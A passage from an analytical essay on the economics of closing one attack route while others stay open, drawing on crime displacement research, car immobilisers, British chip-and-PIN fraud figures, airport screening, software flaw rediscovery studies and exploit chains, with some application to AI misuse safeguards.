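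Suppose gap A takes 18 months to close and someone else will close gap B in 24 months. Every attacker can use either gap, so closing only one gives no protection. Work on A can wait six months without loss, and each month of delay after that adds a month in which B is closed but attackers can still use A.

| Work on A starts | A closes | Months of avoidable exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Month 18 | 0 |
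| Month 6 | Month 24 | 0 |
| Month 12 | Month 30 | 6 |
| Month 24, when B closes | Month 42 | 18 |

It is therefore correct to leave this gap open for six months. "Leave this gap for later" may suggest waiting until B has closed, which would give attackers another year and a half.

The available delay in starting work on A is the time until B closes minus the time needed to close A. Suppose closing A takes 18 months. If B will close in 36 months, work on A can start as late as 18 months from now. If B will close in 12 months, A will close six months after B even if work starts today.

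Uncertainty about when B will close is a reason to start on A early. Suppose B is equally likely to close after 12, 24 or 36 months. The average is still 24, but starting on A now leaves an average of two months' exposure, because A will still be open if B closes after 12 months. Waiting six months raises the average exposure to four months, and waiting a year raises it to eight. If B closes late, the fix for A will sit idle for a while, but that doesn't cancel the harm when B closes early.

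B may also never close, in which case work on A is wasted. Suppose closing A takes 18 months and costs $1 million, and having both gaps closed prevents $200,000 of harm a month. B will close at month 24 or not at all. The owner of A can start at month 6 and finish by then, or wait until month 24 to see whether B closes. If B does close, waiting loses 18 months of protection, worth $3.6 million. If it doesn't, waiting saves $1 million. The two choices are equally good when the chance that B closes is about 22 per cent. At 50 per cent, waiting loses $1.8 million on average to save $500,000, and at 10 per cent it loses $360,000 to save $900,000. The owner may do better than either by starting with the slow but inexpensive parts of the work and delaying the large payments until B's prospects are clearer.

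All these schedules assume that closing A alone achieves nothing. If A were the easiest route in the three-route example, each month of delay would let in 60 attackers whom closing A would have stopped, whether or not the other routes were closed. The advice to wait applies only to a gap whose closure would stop no one while an easier one is open. It doesn't apply to a layer that covers every route, because such a layer leaves no other route to close first. The Effective Altruism Forum post *thoughts on governing catastrophic ai misuse risk* recommends starting with controls on physical steps such as DNA synthesis for a similar reason, since these controls depend much less on whether models are open or how well their safeguards hold.

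The same dependence can occur between two stages of a defender's work. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models defenders who must discover a flaw before they can patch it, so the slower stage limits them. In the paper's first example, the discovery rate is 0.25 and the patching rate is 0.20, both higher than the attackers' growth rate of 0.15. When both sides double their capabilities, the patching rate rises to 1.20, but the discovery rate rises only to 0.50, which is below the attackers' new growth rate of 0.55. The expected number of exploits then has no upper limit. Faster patching wouldn't help, because defenders don't find the flaws fast enough.

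The timing argument doesn't seem to have a canonical source. The nearest precursor to the first reading may be the "wait-and-see" approach that Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn proposed in 2003. Böhme and Moore cite it as another explanation of why companies spend little on security at first and more after an attack. In that approach, however, companies wait because they are uncertain about the threat, not because another route is open.

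Writers on AI and biosecurity have noted that attackers may switch to routes left open, but have not worked out the order in which to close them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on systems made up of several AI agents, notes that blocking one step does not protect the whole system if another route remains reachable. It concludes that defences must close all the relevant routes, but does not say in what order. In biosecurity, the post *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* argues that good defences deter attackers by making success unlikely. A commenter from Founders Pledge, which evaluates charities, replied that this argument needs a further premise about the risk that attackers will turn to something else.

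The argument can also reverse when the alternative route is closed now but will open later. Some people defend AI safeguards as a way to gain time before open-weight models catch up. A safeguard is then most useful at the beginning, and one that takes 18 months to build is of little use if the other route opens in 12.

### Owners who wait for each other

The schedule treats the closing of B as a fact about the world. Often B belongs to another organisation, which is asking itself the same question about A. Economists call this a weakest-link game. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, credit the original analysis to Jack Hirshleifer and its application to computer systems to Hal Varian. In their own version, each owner's expected wealth is

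M − pL(1 − s)(1 − min e) − be − cs

Here M is the owner's starting wealth, p the chance of an attack and L the loss it would cause. The owner chooses a level of protection e between 0 and 1, at a price of b for full protection. The lowest level anyone chooses, min e, determines how well everyone is protected. The owner also chooses a level of self-insurance s, such as backups that reduce the loss, at a price of c for full cover.

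Suppose two uninsured owners each face an expected loss of 100 and can buy full protection for 40. If both protect themselves, each pays 40. If neither does, each loses 100. If only one does, that owner pays 40 and still loses 100. Neither wants to be the only one who pays, so both can stay unprotected indefinitely, although they would be better off if they acted together.

An owner who can't see what the other is doing should buy protection only if the chance that the other will buy it exceeds 40 per cent. With more owners, that threshold is harder to reach, even when they trust one another. If there are ten, and each thinks every other owner has an independent 90 per cent chance of buying protection, the chance that all nine others will buy it is only 39 per cent, so none of them should.

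Self-insurance makes cooperation even harder, because it works whatever the others do. If full insurance costs 50, an owner in the two-person game should choose protection over insurance only when more than 90 per cent sure that the other owner will also choose protection. The owners may then all buy insurance at 50, even though protection would have cost each of them 40 and worked if they had all chosen it.

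The difficulty is that each owner has to act without knowing what the others will do. If the first owner visibly spends 40, the second gains by spending 40 too, because that saves it 100. The first owner can foresee this, so it is worth going first. In the schedule, starting work on A can therefore raise the chance that B closes, which the calculation treated as fixed. Announcing that A can wait for B may lower that chance.

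A rule may help where owners can't rely on each other. *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulated 5,000 organisations, 50 ransomware gangs and 200 insurers, with sizes and costs based on published data. Every participant chose whatever maximised its own expected wealth. The organisations lost heavily when they set their own security spending. They did better when a rule made each spend at least 2 per cent of its resources on security in every round. Compulsory insurance made almost no difference.

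Hastings and Sethumadhavan conclude that the main obstacle is poor coordination and that security is a weakest-link game. Their result supports the claim about coordination more clearly than the claim about weakest links. In the simulation, an organisation's own security determines its chance of stopping an attack, while in the strict weakest-link game everybody shares the lowest level of protection. Organisations can benefit from one another's spending in other ways. In Schechter and Smith's formula, for example, a victim who discovers the thief's method reduces what the thief can steal from everyone else who uses the same software.

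### False reassurance, diverted money and uninformed attackers

Critics sometimes argue that partial mitigations do harm by making people feel safer than they are. This objection applies especially to the timing argument, because it recommends work whose benefit comes later. In the three-route example, a defender who closes the middle route first has not yet stopped anyone. If he then feels secure and puts off closing the cheapest route by six months, 90 attackers can get through for another six months. He might have kept his attention on the cheapest route if he had left the middle one alone.

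Anthropic recently overlooked an open gap in its own safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's blocking filters did not run on traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The February 2026 report, published during that period, described regular tests to check that the filters worked uniformly on Anthropic's own service and on two cloud platforms, and rated the risk in this category "very low but not negligible". As Zvi noted, the company later reclassified the February risk as low. The episode shows that a careful account of the known routes can omit one, but not that having filters made the company less careful, as the objection claims. A company can guard against both problems by reporting which routes remain open as well as which controls it has installed.

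The complaint about money is easier to test, because we can compare two uses of the same resources. Suppose one team needs a year to close either the cheapest or the middle route. If it starts with the cheapest, it stops 60 attackers after the first year and 90 after the second. If it starts with the middle route, it still stops 90 after the second year but none after the first, so 60 attackers get through for an extra year.

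That loss occurs only if the team could have done either job. Barth and colleagues assume that a budget can be moved without penalty, which is reasonable for general security staff but less so for specialists. People who design filters may not be able to vet customers or guard a data centre. If the easier gap belongs to another company, the money was probably never available to close it.

An unnecessary defence can also make the other defences more expensive to run. In Böhme and Moore's example, a twelfth defence costs 1 by itself and another 1.1 because it has to coexist with the other eleven. Defenders should therefore be willing to drop controls as well as add them. Anthropic, for example, reduced its emphasis on offline monitoring, in which slower classifiers look for misuse after the event. It presented this as a safeguard in 2025, but gave it less emphasis by February 2026 because the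 results had not been actionable enough to justify the priority.

Böhme and Moore's model assumes that the attacker knows the true cost of every route, but real attackers may not. Suppose that ten of the 40 attackers who can afford the middle route have never heard of the cheapest one and would give up if the middle route failed. Closing the middle route alone then stops ten attackers instead of none. So closing a well-known route can be sensible even if experts know of an easier one.

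The benefit lasts only while the attackers don't know about the easier route. If somebody publishes it a month later, the ten attackers can switch to it, and closing the middle route again stops nobody for the time being. A defender who relies on the attackers' ignorance should therefore use that time to close the easier route.

Defenders can also be wrong about which route is cheapest. The commenter from Founders Pledge passed on a biosecurity expert's worry about "pandemic Maginot lines", meaning strong defences against the expected threat that leave another route open. In Böhme and Moore's model, the defender usually corrects such a mistake after an attack reveals it. When the first attack could be catastrophic, the defender has to test the routes himself or spend more on layers that work whichever route the attacker takes.

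## Evidence from crime prevention and payment fraud

If the open-window objection held for ordinary crime, nearly every theft that a new lock prevented would be replaced by another elsewhere. Criminologists have looked for this displacement for decades, typically by counting offences in the area that got the new measure, in the surrounding area where displaced offenders would be likely to go, and in a similar area further away for comparison.

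Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting and cameras to make an offence harder or riskier to commit. The 102 evaluations that made it possible to look for displacement contained 574 separate checks. They found displacement in 26 per cent of the checks. In 27 per cent they found the opposite, that crime also fell where the measure did not apply, which criminologists call diffusion of benefit.

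The 26 per cent is the share of checks that showed signs of displacement, not the share of crime that moved. A check counted the same whether one burglary in ten had moved or nine in ten. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and recommends using the results only as a general guide. Guerette and Bowers could use only 13 of the studies to compare the crime that moved to nearby areas with the crime prevented. Where some crime had moved, it was usually less than the measure had prevented.

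Later reviews support this. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, found that crime usually fell in the surrounding areas too, although they couldn't test that pattern statistically. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers 43 studies of areas larger than the usual few streets, and displacement was uncommon there too. But researchers can find only the kinds of displacement they look for, and burglary figures for the next neighbourhood won't show that a burglar has switched to card fraud.

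Unprotected targets can benefit when offenders don't know which targets are protected. Ayres and Levitt found this in 1998 for Lojack, a hidden device for tracing stolen cars. A thief couldn't tell which cars had one, so stealing any car became less attractive.

### Engine immobilisers

Car theft allows a more exact measurement because the European Union required the same device, an electronic immobiliser, in all new cars from October 1998. An immobiliser keeps the engine from starting without the right key. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with one rose from about 20 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent in 1998.

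*The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used Dutch records for 24 car models from 1995 to 2008 to measure how immobilizers affected theft. It compared cars built before and after the device became standard in each model, adjusting for the car's age, year of manufacture and the calendar year. To measure displacement, it also compared the theft of unprotected cars before and after protected cars of the same model went on sale.

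They report that the device made theft 72 per cent less likely, that theft of unprotected cars rose by 26 per cent, and that the net reduction was 46 per cent. These figures are coefficients from a regression on the logarithm of the theft rate, and reading them directly as percentages overstates large falls. Converted correctly, they give a gap of 51 per cent between protected and unprotected cars, a rise of 30 per cent for unprotected cars and a net reduction of 37 per cent. The raw data fit the smaller gap, since thieves took 1.87 of every thousand protected cars a year and 3.89 of every thousand unprotected ones, a difference of 52 per cent. The estimate of displacement to unprotected cars is also rough, because the data fit almost any rise between zero and about 65 per cent.

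The net reduction applies to a country where every car has an immobiliser. The gain was probably much smaller while old cars were still common. Suppose thieves steal 200 cars a year and half of all cars then get immobilisers. Using the converted estimates, thefts of cars with immobilisers fall from 100 to 63 and thefts of cars without them rise from 100 to 130, so the total falls only to 193. If nine in ten cars have immobilisers, the total falls to about 140.

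An immobiliser is equally hard to defeat in both cases, but in the second the thieves have fewer old cars to turn to. The calculation assumes that an old car's risk rises by the same 30 per cent however few old cars are left, which can't be confirmed from the study. If that is roughly right, the Dutch figures support the timing argument. The overall benefit of immobilisers was small in the first years but became much larger as old cars were scrapped, and by 2010 almost 90 per cent of Dutch cars had one.

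Few thieves seem to have turned to other options. Some stole the keys first, but Van Ours and Vollaard cite anecdotal evidence that only a minority of offenders did this, and motorcycle theft fell throughout the period. Thieves took about ten years to find a technical way to disable the immobiliser. The device added at most €50 to the cost of making a car, which works out at €1,500 for each theft prevented in the study. With the converted estimate, the cost is nearer €1,900, still well below the harm from a stolen car, which is €5,000 or more by most estimates.

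### Chip and PIN

British payment cards provide a longer record of banks closing several routes one after another. Until the mid-2000s, shoppers usually signed for purchases, and criminals could copy a card's details from its magnetic stripe. Chip and PIN replaced the stripe with a chip that was harder to copy and the signature with a secret number. According to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS*, the system began in January 2005 and became compulsory in equipped shops in February 2006.

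It left two routes open. Criminals could still use stolen card details to buy things online, by phone or by post, which the industry calls card-not-present fraud. They could also put copied details on a fake card and use it abroad, where many shops and cash machines still read the stripe.

The table shows losses on British cards in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation. The figures up to 2008 come from APACS, then the payments industry's trade association, as reported by Electronic Payments International. Those for 2009 to 2018 come from UK Finance's *Fraud the Facts 2019* (2019), and the rest from UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). The total includes identity theft, in which a criminal opens or takes over a card account in someone else's name.

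| Year | Card not present | Counterfeit | Lost, stolen or not received | All card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 151 | 130 | 187 | 505 |
| 2005 | 183 | 97 | 129 | 439 |
| 2006 | 213 | 99 | 84 | 427 |
| 2007 | 291 | 144 | 66 | 535 |
| 2008 | 328 | 170 | 64 | 610 |
| 2009 | 266 | 81 | 54 | 440 |
| 2010 | 227 | 48 | 53 | 365 |
| 2011 | 221 | 36 | 61 | 341 |
| 2012 | 247 | 42 | 68 | 390 |
| 2013 | 301 | 43 | 69 | 450 |
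| 2014 | 332 | 48 | 70 | 479 |
| 2015 | 398 | 46 | 86 | 568 |
| 2016 | 432 | 37 | 109 | 618 |
| 2017 | 408 | 24 | 103 | 565 |
| 2018 | 506 | 16 | 101 | 671 |
| 2019 | 470 | 13 | 100 | 621 |
| 2020 | 453 | 9 | 83 | 574 |
| 2021 | 413 | 5 | 81 | 525 |
| 2022 | 396 | 5 | 104 | 556 |
| 2023 | 361 | 5 | 107 | 551 |
| 2024 | 413 | 4 | 115 | 593 |
| 2025 | 424 | 5 | 113 | 595 |

In its first two years, chip and PIN reduced the kinds of fraud it was meant to prevent. Losses from lost, stolen and intercepted cards fell by £103 million and counterfeit losses by £31 million, while card-not-present losses rose by £62 million. Even if displaced criminals caused all of that rise, displacement offset 46 per cent of the reduction, and total losses across these categories still fell by £72 million.

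By 2008, total losses were £105 million higher than before chip and PIN. Losses at UK retailers still fell by 67 per cent between 2004 and 2009, according to Electronic Payments International. The increase in total losses came from the routes that chip and PIN had left open. Fraud abroad made up 39 per cent of losses in 2007, according to Finextra's *Card fraud abroad pushes UK losses up 25%*, mostly because criminals copied British cards for use in countries that had not yet adopted the chip.

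The rise in counterfeit fraud abroad is hard to explain except as displacement, since the criminals used the same stolen data and only changed the country. The cause of the rise in card-not-present fraud is less clear. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reported APACS's claim that chip and PIN had forced fraudsters online. But online shopping grew from £6.6 billion in 2001 to £41.2 billion in 2008, more than twice as fast as card-not-present losses, so much of the fraud might have happened anyway. No comparable country kept signatures and had the same growth in online shopping, so nobody can say how much of the fraud would have happened without chip and PIN.

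Card spending was growing too. Criminals took 14.1p of every £100 spent in 2004 and 9.5p in 2006, according to Finextra's *UK online banking crime rises as card and cheque fraud falls*. UK Finance puts the figure for 2008 at 12.4p, so even in the worst year for displacement, fraud took a smaller share of card spending than it had before chip and PIN.

### What happened when the other routes narrowed

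Around 2009 both open routes became harder to use. More foreign shops and cash machines could read chips, and more online shops used 3-D Secure, which asked customers for a password that their bank checked. Between 2008 and 2011, counterfeit losses fell by 79 per cent, card-not-present losses by 33 per cent and total losses by 44 per cent.

Counterfeit fraud is the best test of whether the first measure gained value from the second. While British cards had chips but other countries had few chip readers, counterfeit losses dipped, then rose to 31 per cent above their 2004 level. They fell sharply once the readers spread, and by 2025 they were 96 per cent below that level. A chip reader abroad can't protect a card that has no chip, so the later gain depended on the earlier work. Replacing customers' cards took British banks years. If they had waited for other countries to install chip readers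 before starting, criminals could have kept copying British cards for several more years.

The same thing happened to Australian cards. AusPayNet's *Australian Payments Fraud Details and Data 2016* (2016) shows that counterfeit fraud on these cards fell by 10 per cent in Australia in 2015 but rose by 77 per cent abroad. AusPayNet, the payments industry's association, attributed most of the rise to criminals rushing to use counterfeit cards in American shops before the United States stopped accepting the magnetic stripe.

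Chip and PIN cut losses from cards stolen in the post from £73 million to £15 million within two years, because a thief who intercepted a card usually didn't have the PIN. Unlike the early defences in Böhme and Moore's model, it reduced total losses well before anyone had dealt with the other routes to fraud.

There are two reasons for caution about the fall after 2008. First, banks were getting better at spotting unusual payments, which would have reduced every type of fraud, so not all of the fall can be due to chips and passwords. Second, the figures count what banks and shops lost, but not what customers lost when their banks refused to refund them. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, pointed out that banks introduced 3-D Secure with terms that could make customers liable for fraud. Some of the losses that seemed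 to disappear may therefore have shifted to customers. UK Finance said in 2019 that banks refunded customers in more than 98 per cent of cases, but that was the industry's own analysis and came years later.

Online banking losses fell in 2010, although some observers had thought criminals were simply moving there from card fraud. ITPro's *Card fraud drops as criminals switch to online banking* noted that phishing attacks, which trick people into revealing their passwords, rose by 14 per cent in 2009. But Action Fraud's *Fraud losses on cards drop* gives online banking losses of £46.7 million for 2010, 29 per cent less than the year before.

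Losses rose again after 2011. Card-not-present losses more than doubled by 2018, while losses from lost and stolen cards rose slowly as thieves went back to taking the card itself, often with its PIN. In 2019, British card issuers began to require a second proof of identity, such as a passcode sent to the customer's phone, for many online purchases. Card-not-present losses fell from £506 million in 2018 to £361 million in 2023, but rose to £424 million in 2025.

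According to UK Finance, criminals now trick customers into giving up the passcodes. The extra work has led them to steal smaller amounts more often. Card-not-present cases rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to a record 3.2 million in 2025, while the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. The consumer organisation Which? says the checks "briefly deterred" card fraudsters. That fairly describes the number of crimes, but the money lost in 2025 was still 16 per cent below its 2018 peak.

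Other frauds grew after the online route became harder. Identity theft involving cards rose from £38 million in 2019 to £79 million in 2023, before falling to £54 million. Scams in which criminals persuade victims to make a bank transfer cost £421 million in 2020 and £576 million in 2025. We can't tell how many of these scammers used to steal card details. AusPayNet's *Australian Payment Fraud 2020* (2020) reports a similar pattern in Australia, where all the main types of card fraud fell in 2019 while scams increased. Some of the fall in online card fraud coincided with new industry rules on online payments, according to AusPayNet's *Card fraud declines sharply in 2019* (2020).

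Bank-transfer scams have since shifted too. Banks can check whether the name on an account matches the person the customer means to pay, which helps when a criminal has diverted a payment meant for a solicitor or a supplier. Diverted payments and impersonation made up more than half of losses from these scams in 2020 and less than a quarter in 2025. But a name check is little help to someone who believes in a fake investment and intends to pay the person selling it. Investment, purchase, romance and advance-fee scams cost £437 million in 2025, up 35 per cent in a year.

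Over the whole period, total card losses rose from £505 million to £595 million, but fell after adjusting for inflation. Losses per £100 spent fell from 14.1p to 5.7p. Attempted card fraud, which includes both the fraud that banks blocked and the fraud that succeeded, grew from about £1.6 billion in 2016 to £1.9 billion in 2025, although the share that succeeded fell from 39 to 31 per cent.

We can't determine from the record how much any single measure reduced fraud by itself. Britain did not tighten online payments before replacing signatures in shops with chip and PIN, so we can't compare the effect of online checks with and without chip and PIN.

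### Airport metal detectors

The strongest evidence for the open-window objection comes from research on terrorism. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents between 1968 and 1988. American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and other countries followed. Enders and Sandler had no untreated group for comparison, so they estimated how different kinds of attack normally rose and fell together, then looked for a change in each kind after screening began.

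Hijackings fell sharply after airports introduced metal detectors, but there were more hostage-takings of other kinds, which the detectors could not prevent. Enders and Sandler found a similar shift after the United States fortified its embassies, when terrorists assassinated more officials outside them. They took this as evidence that terrorists switch between forms of attack when one becomes harder relative to others, much as shoppers switch products when prices change.

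The study gives weaker evidence of cause than the immobiliser study, because other things changed at about the same time. For example, the United States and Cuba agreed in February 1973 to prosecute or return hijackers, which made Cuba a less attractive destination. The study also counts incidents, so it can't by itself show the net effect on harm. Hijacking an airliner with 150 passengers counts as one incident, and so does kidnapping one executive. If a group kidnaps an executive instead of hijacking an airliner, displacement measured by number of attacks is 100 per cent, but far fewer people are in danger.

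### When to expect displacement

Blocked offenders seem much more likely to try something else when they badly want the result. In the immobiliser study, the device cut theft by about half among the two cheapest classes of car. Among executive cars, the estimated reduction was 15 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Police investigators told van Ours and Vollaard that the device mainly deterred people who wanted a joyride or a way home after a night out. Professionals who stole cars to sell them had more reason to find another method. The difference between car classes fits the investigators' account, but it could have other causes, such as better existing security on some expensive cars.

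Displacement is also more likely when offenders can use their existing skills and tools on the next route. Learning a new kind of crime takes time, so van Ours and Vollaard expected car thieves who switched to choose a closely related one, such as motorcycle theft. Card fraudsters could switch more easily than car thieves, because they could use the same stolen details at a foreign cash machine or, with some additions, in an online shop. Hijackers can probably use some of their training and contacts to take hostages on the ground.

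For crime to be displaced, the alternative has to be easy as well as familiar. Old cars were parked on the same streets as new ones and could be started in the same way as before, so thieves could switch to them with little extra effort. As old cars disappeared, thieves had to steal keys or bring a truck to take the car away. Similarly, criminals who wanted to use copied British cards had to find countries that were slower to adopt the new technology. In both cases, displacement was probably high at first and fell as the alternatives became scarcer. A single average for the whole period would hide this change.

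These conditions make ordinary theft a poor guide to rare attacks by committed people. Most offenders in the displacement reviews had modest aims and could give up without losing much. A lock that stops 90 per cent of them looks very effective in the statistics, even if the remaining 10 per cent are the people who would attempt something worse. Theft is also common enough for researchers to measure a shift of a few per cent. If an attack happens only once in decades, they would see nothing for years, whether the measure had stopped someone or sent him to another route.

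Partial displacement is also harder to accept when a single attack could kill thousands of people. A bank still saves money if half of the fraud it blocks returns, but blocking one method of attack saves no lives if the only capable attacker switches to an equally deadly one.

Even a determined attacker may have no substitute, though. Terrorists in the 1970s who could no longer board a plane with a gun had plenty of other ways to take hostages. But someone trying to build a weapon of mass destruction may have only a few routes, each requiring scarce materials and skills. If he can't get what the next route requires, closing the first may stop him.

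## Evidence from software flaws and patching

Closing one route hinders an attacker less when he can find many others, and in software nobody knows how many he can find. Developers issue patches, which are updates that users install, to repair the flaws they know about, but attackers may know of others. In 2014 Bruce Schneier asked in *The Atlantic* whether software flaws are sparse or dense, and Geer (2015) took up the question in *The Undiscovered*. If flaws are sparse, each repair meaningfully reduces the number left, but if they are dense, an attacker who loses one soon finds another.

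Geer and Schneier disagree less than it seems about how common software flaws are. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes Geer's belief that flaws are scarce enough for one buyer to corner the world market in them. Schneier calls them plentiful but unevenly spread, so that removing the many easy ones greatly improves security. Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) suggests that flaws are sparse inside a heavily studied program such as the Chrome browser, but that the world's enormous amount of code changes fast and keeps gaining new flaws.

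On that view, how much fixing one flaw reduces risk depends on what the attacker is after. An attacker who has to break into Chrome may have few flaws to choose from, but one who will accept any program on a company's network has many more, so a repair to Chrome hardly affects him.

Grossman (2025) illustrates the sceptical case with a simple example in *Paradoxes of Vulnerability Management*, published on the website of the security vendor Root Evidence. A company has one critical system connected to the internet, and a break-in would cost it $1 million. A scan finds five flaws, all equally easy to find and use, and each costs $10,000 to fix. Fixing up to four of them leaves the possible loss at $1 million, while fixing all five removes it for $50,000. If one of the five would cost $2 million to fix, Grossman advises the company not to fix the other four, but to retire the system, move its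 work elsewhere or consider insurance.

Grossman's thought experiment counts the size of the loss but not its probability. As with other alternative routes, the first repair is nearly worthless only if attackers are very likely to succeed with each flaw. If they have an independent 90 per cent chance of finding and using each flaw in a year, fixing one reduces the expected loss by only $90. At 10 per cent, the reduction is $66,000, well above the $10,000 cost of the repair. The conclusion also assumes the scan found every flaw. If there is a sixth, fixing all five doesn't remove the risk either, so the $50,000 is a bargain only if flaws are sparse.

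### Falling discovery rates

Geer suggests studying software flaws with a method ecologists use to count frogs in a pond. They remove the frogs they catch, then spend the same time catching more. If the first catch is 78 and the second is 57, the catch has fallen by 27 per cent. That suggests the first catch took 27 per cent of the frogs, so the pond originally held about 290. Developers remove flaws by repairing them, so if people keep searching equally hard and find fewer, the flaws are probably running out.

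Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used the May 2003 edition of a public database of flaws to look for a decline in the rate at which flaws are discovered. He ran regressions on four operating-system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws and Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, and found no significant decline in any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year they first appeared in released software, only 1999 showed a clear decline among the four years from 1997 to 2000. All 1,391 flaws pooled together also showed a decline, but Rescorla warned that the pooled data exaggerated it. Even with the pooled data, he estimated that finding half the flaws would take years, about two and a half according to one passage and three and a half according to another.

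He concluded that the evidence didn't justify the effort that people were putting into finding flaws. A researcher who publishes a flaw tells attackers about it, and they can use it against everyone who hasn't yet installed the patch. If the researcher keeps quiet, attackers may never find it. But if they do, they can exploit it secretly for a while, and the public attacks follow once the secret is out. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

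p × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm

where p is the chance that attackers would find the flaw by themselves. If p is 10 per cent, the secret harm has to be more than nine times the public harm before publishing is worthwhile.

The public harm in this formula comes largely from slow patching, and Rescorla accepts that automatic updates would make publishing more attractive. He also says his data are in bad shape, so his failure to find a decline is weak evidence that there was none.

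In 2006 Ozment and Schechter responded in *Milk or Wine* with better data on one operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They used the developers' records to establish when each flaw had entered the code. Rescorla's database could omit older affected versions of a program, so old flaws could look new.

Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws in OpenBSD, and 87 of them were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the report dates suggested that people had found 68 per cent of the old flaws, and that the expected wait for the next one had grown from 20 days to 42.

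This is good evidence that repairs can deplete the flaws in a fixed body of code, at least when its developers take security seriously. But depletion was slow, and by the model's estimate about 40 old flaws remained. An attacker who needed only one still had many to look for, although finding one took about twice as long as before. That assumes people searched equally hard throughout, which Ozment and Schechter couldn't check. Code added after the first version also introduced 53 flaws.

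In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable over time, although today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors did.

### Rediscovery

If a program has few flaws, two people who search it should often find the same one. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of them serious, reported to software makers. In 12.7 per cent of cases, somebody else had independently reported the same flaw.

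Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied data on a rarer collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. A private group, which they call BUSBY, gave the RAND Corporation the data on its exploits. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to attack a system, and a zero-day flaw is one for which nobody has released a patch. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of BUSBY's flaws other people had found and made public.

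| Study | Flaws | Share that others also found |
|---|---|---|
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, July 2015 to November 2016 | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL, an encryption library | 2 of 57 |
| Ablon and Bogart | BUSBY's stockpile, over 90 days | 0.9% |
| Ablon and Bogart | BUSBY's stockpile, over one year | 5.8% |
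| Ablon and Bogart | BUSBY's stockpile, over 14 years | 40% |

Much of the difference comes from who was searching. Herr and colleagues compared people who reported flaws to the same software maker and sometimes used the same automated tools. Ablon and Bogart compared a secret stockpile with public discoveries, and suggest that private groups look for different flaws with different methods. The time allowed for a second discovery also matters, as the RAND figures show. Herr and colleagues could usually count a second report only until the flaw became public, because after that people had little reason to report it again.

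Neither study measures how often two secret stockpiles contain the same flaw. Jason Healey of Columbia University raised this objection to the RAND study in The Intercept (2017), because critics of government stockpiles worry mainly about flaws that other states and criminals also hold in secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also says that BUSBY's collection is small and may be unusual. Herr and colleagues report that attackers had already been using one of the five serious flaws in a leak of exploits from the US National Security Agency, but caution that nobody knows how representative those five were.

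Low rediscovery could mean that there are many flaws or that each one is very hard to find, as Ablon and Bogart point out, so it doesn't show whether flaws are sparse or dense. The difference matters to a defender because an attacker can easily replace a patched flaw if there are many others, but may struggle if each takes months to find.

In either case, a repair chosen without knowledge of the attacker will rarely remove a flaw the attacker holds. At a loss rate of 5.8 per cent a year, an attacker with ten flaws would lose about one every two years. The exploit lifetimes in the same study suggest a faster loss, since a quarter of BUSBY's exploits lasted no more than about 18 months. But the average lifetime was 6.9 years, and the group took a median of only 22 days to build a working exploit after finding a usable flaw.

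### Exploit chains

So far this section has treated each flaw as a complete route for an attacker, but an attacker often needs several flaws. Browsers, for example, run web pages in a sandbox, which limits what the pages' code can reach on the computer. An attacker who takks control inside the sandbox still needs another flaw to get out. Gaynor lists sandboxing among the measures that remove no flaws but make attacks harder, because attackers have to chain flaws together. Fixing any flaw in a chain breaks that chain even if the others stay open, so each fix acts as a layer of defence.

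Flaws that do the same job in a chain are still alternatives. Suppose that three of Grossman's five flaws let an attacker into the sandbox and the other two let the attacker out. They make six chains. Fixing one of the first three flaws leaves four chains, while fixing one of the other two leaves three chains. Fixing both of the flaws that let the attacker out leaves none, so the company can protect the system for $20,000 with three flaws still open.

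With the sandbox, a partial repair also removes a larger share of the risk. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each flaw, his chance of completing a chain is about 5 per cent, compared with 41 per cent when any one of the five flaws is enough. Fixing one of the two flaws that let him escape the sandbox reduces this to 2.7 per cent. Rating each flaw separately can lead people to overlook such a repair, because a flaw that looks minor by itself may be one of the few that complete a chain.

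How long a broken chain delays an attacker depends on whether he has a spare flaw for the missing step. Herr and colleagues note that an intelligence agency may be able to combine flaws that are of little use separately, while less capable groups may have to wait for one that gives them immediate access. A sandbox may therefore stop the less capable groups altogether but only add to an agency's costs.

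### The flaws that attackers use

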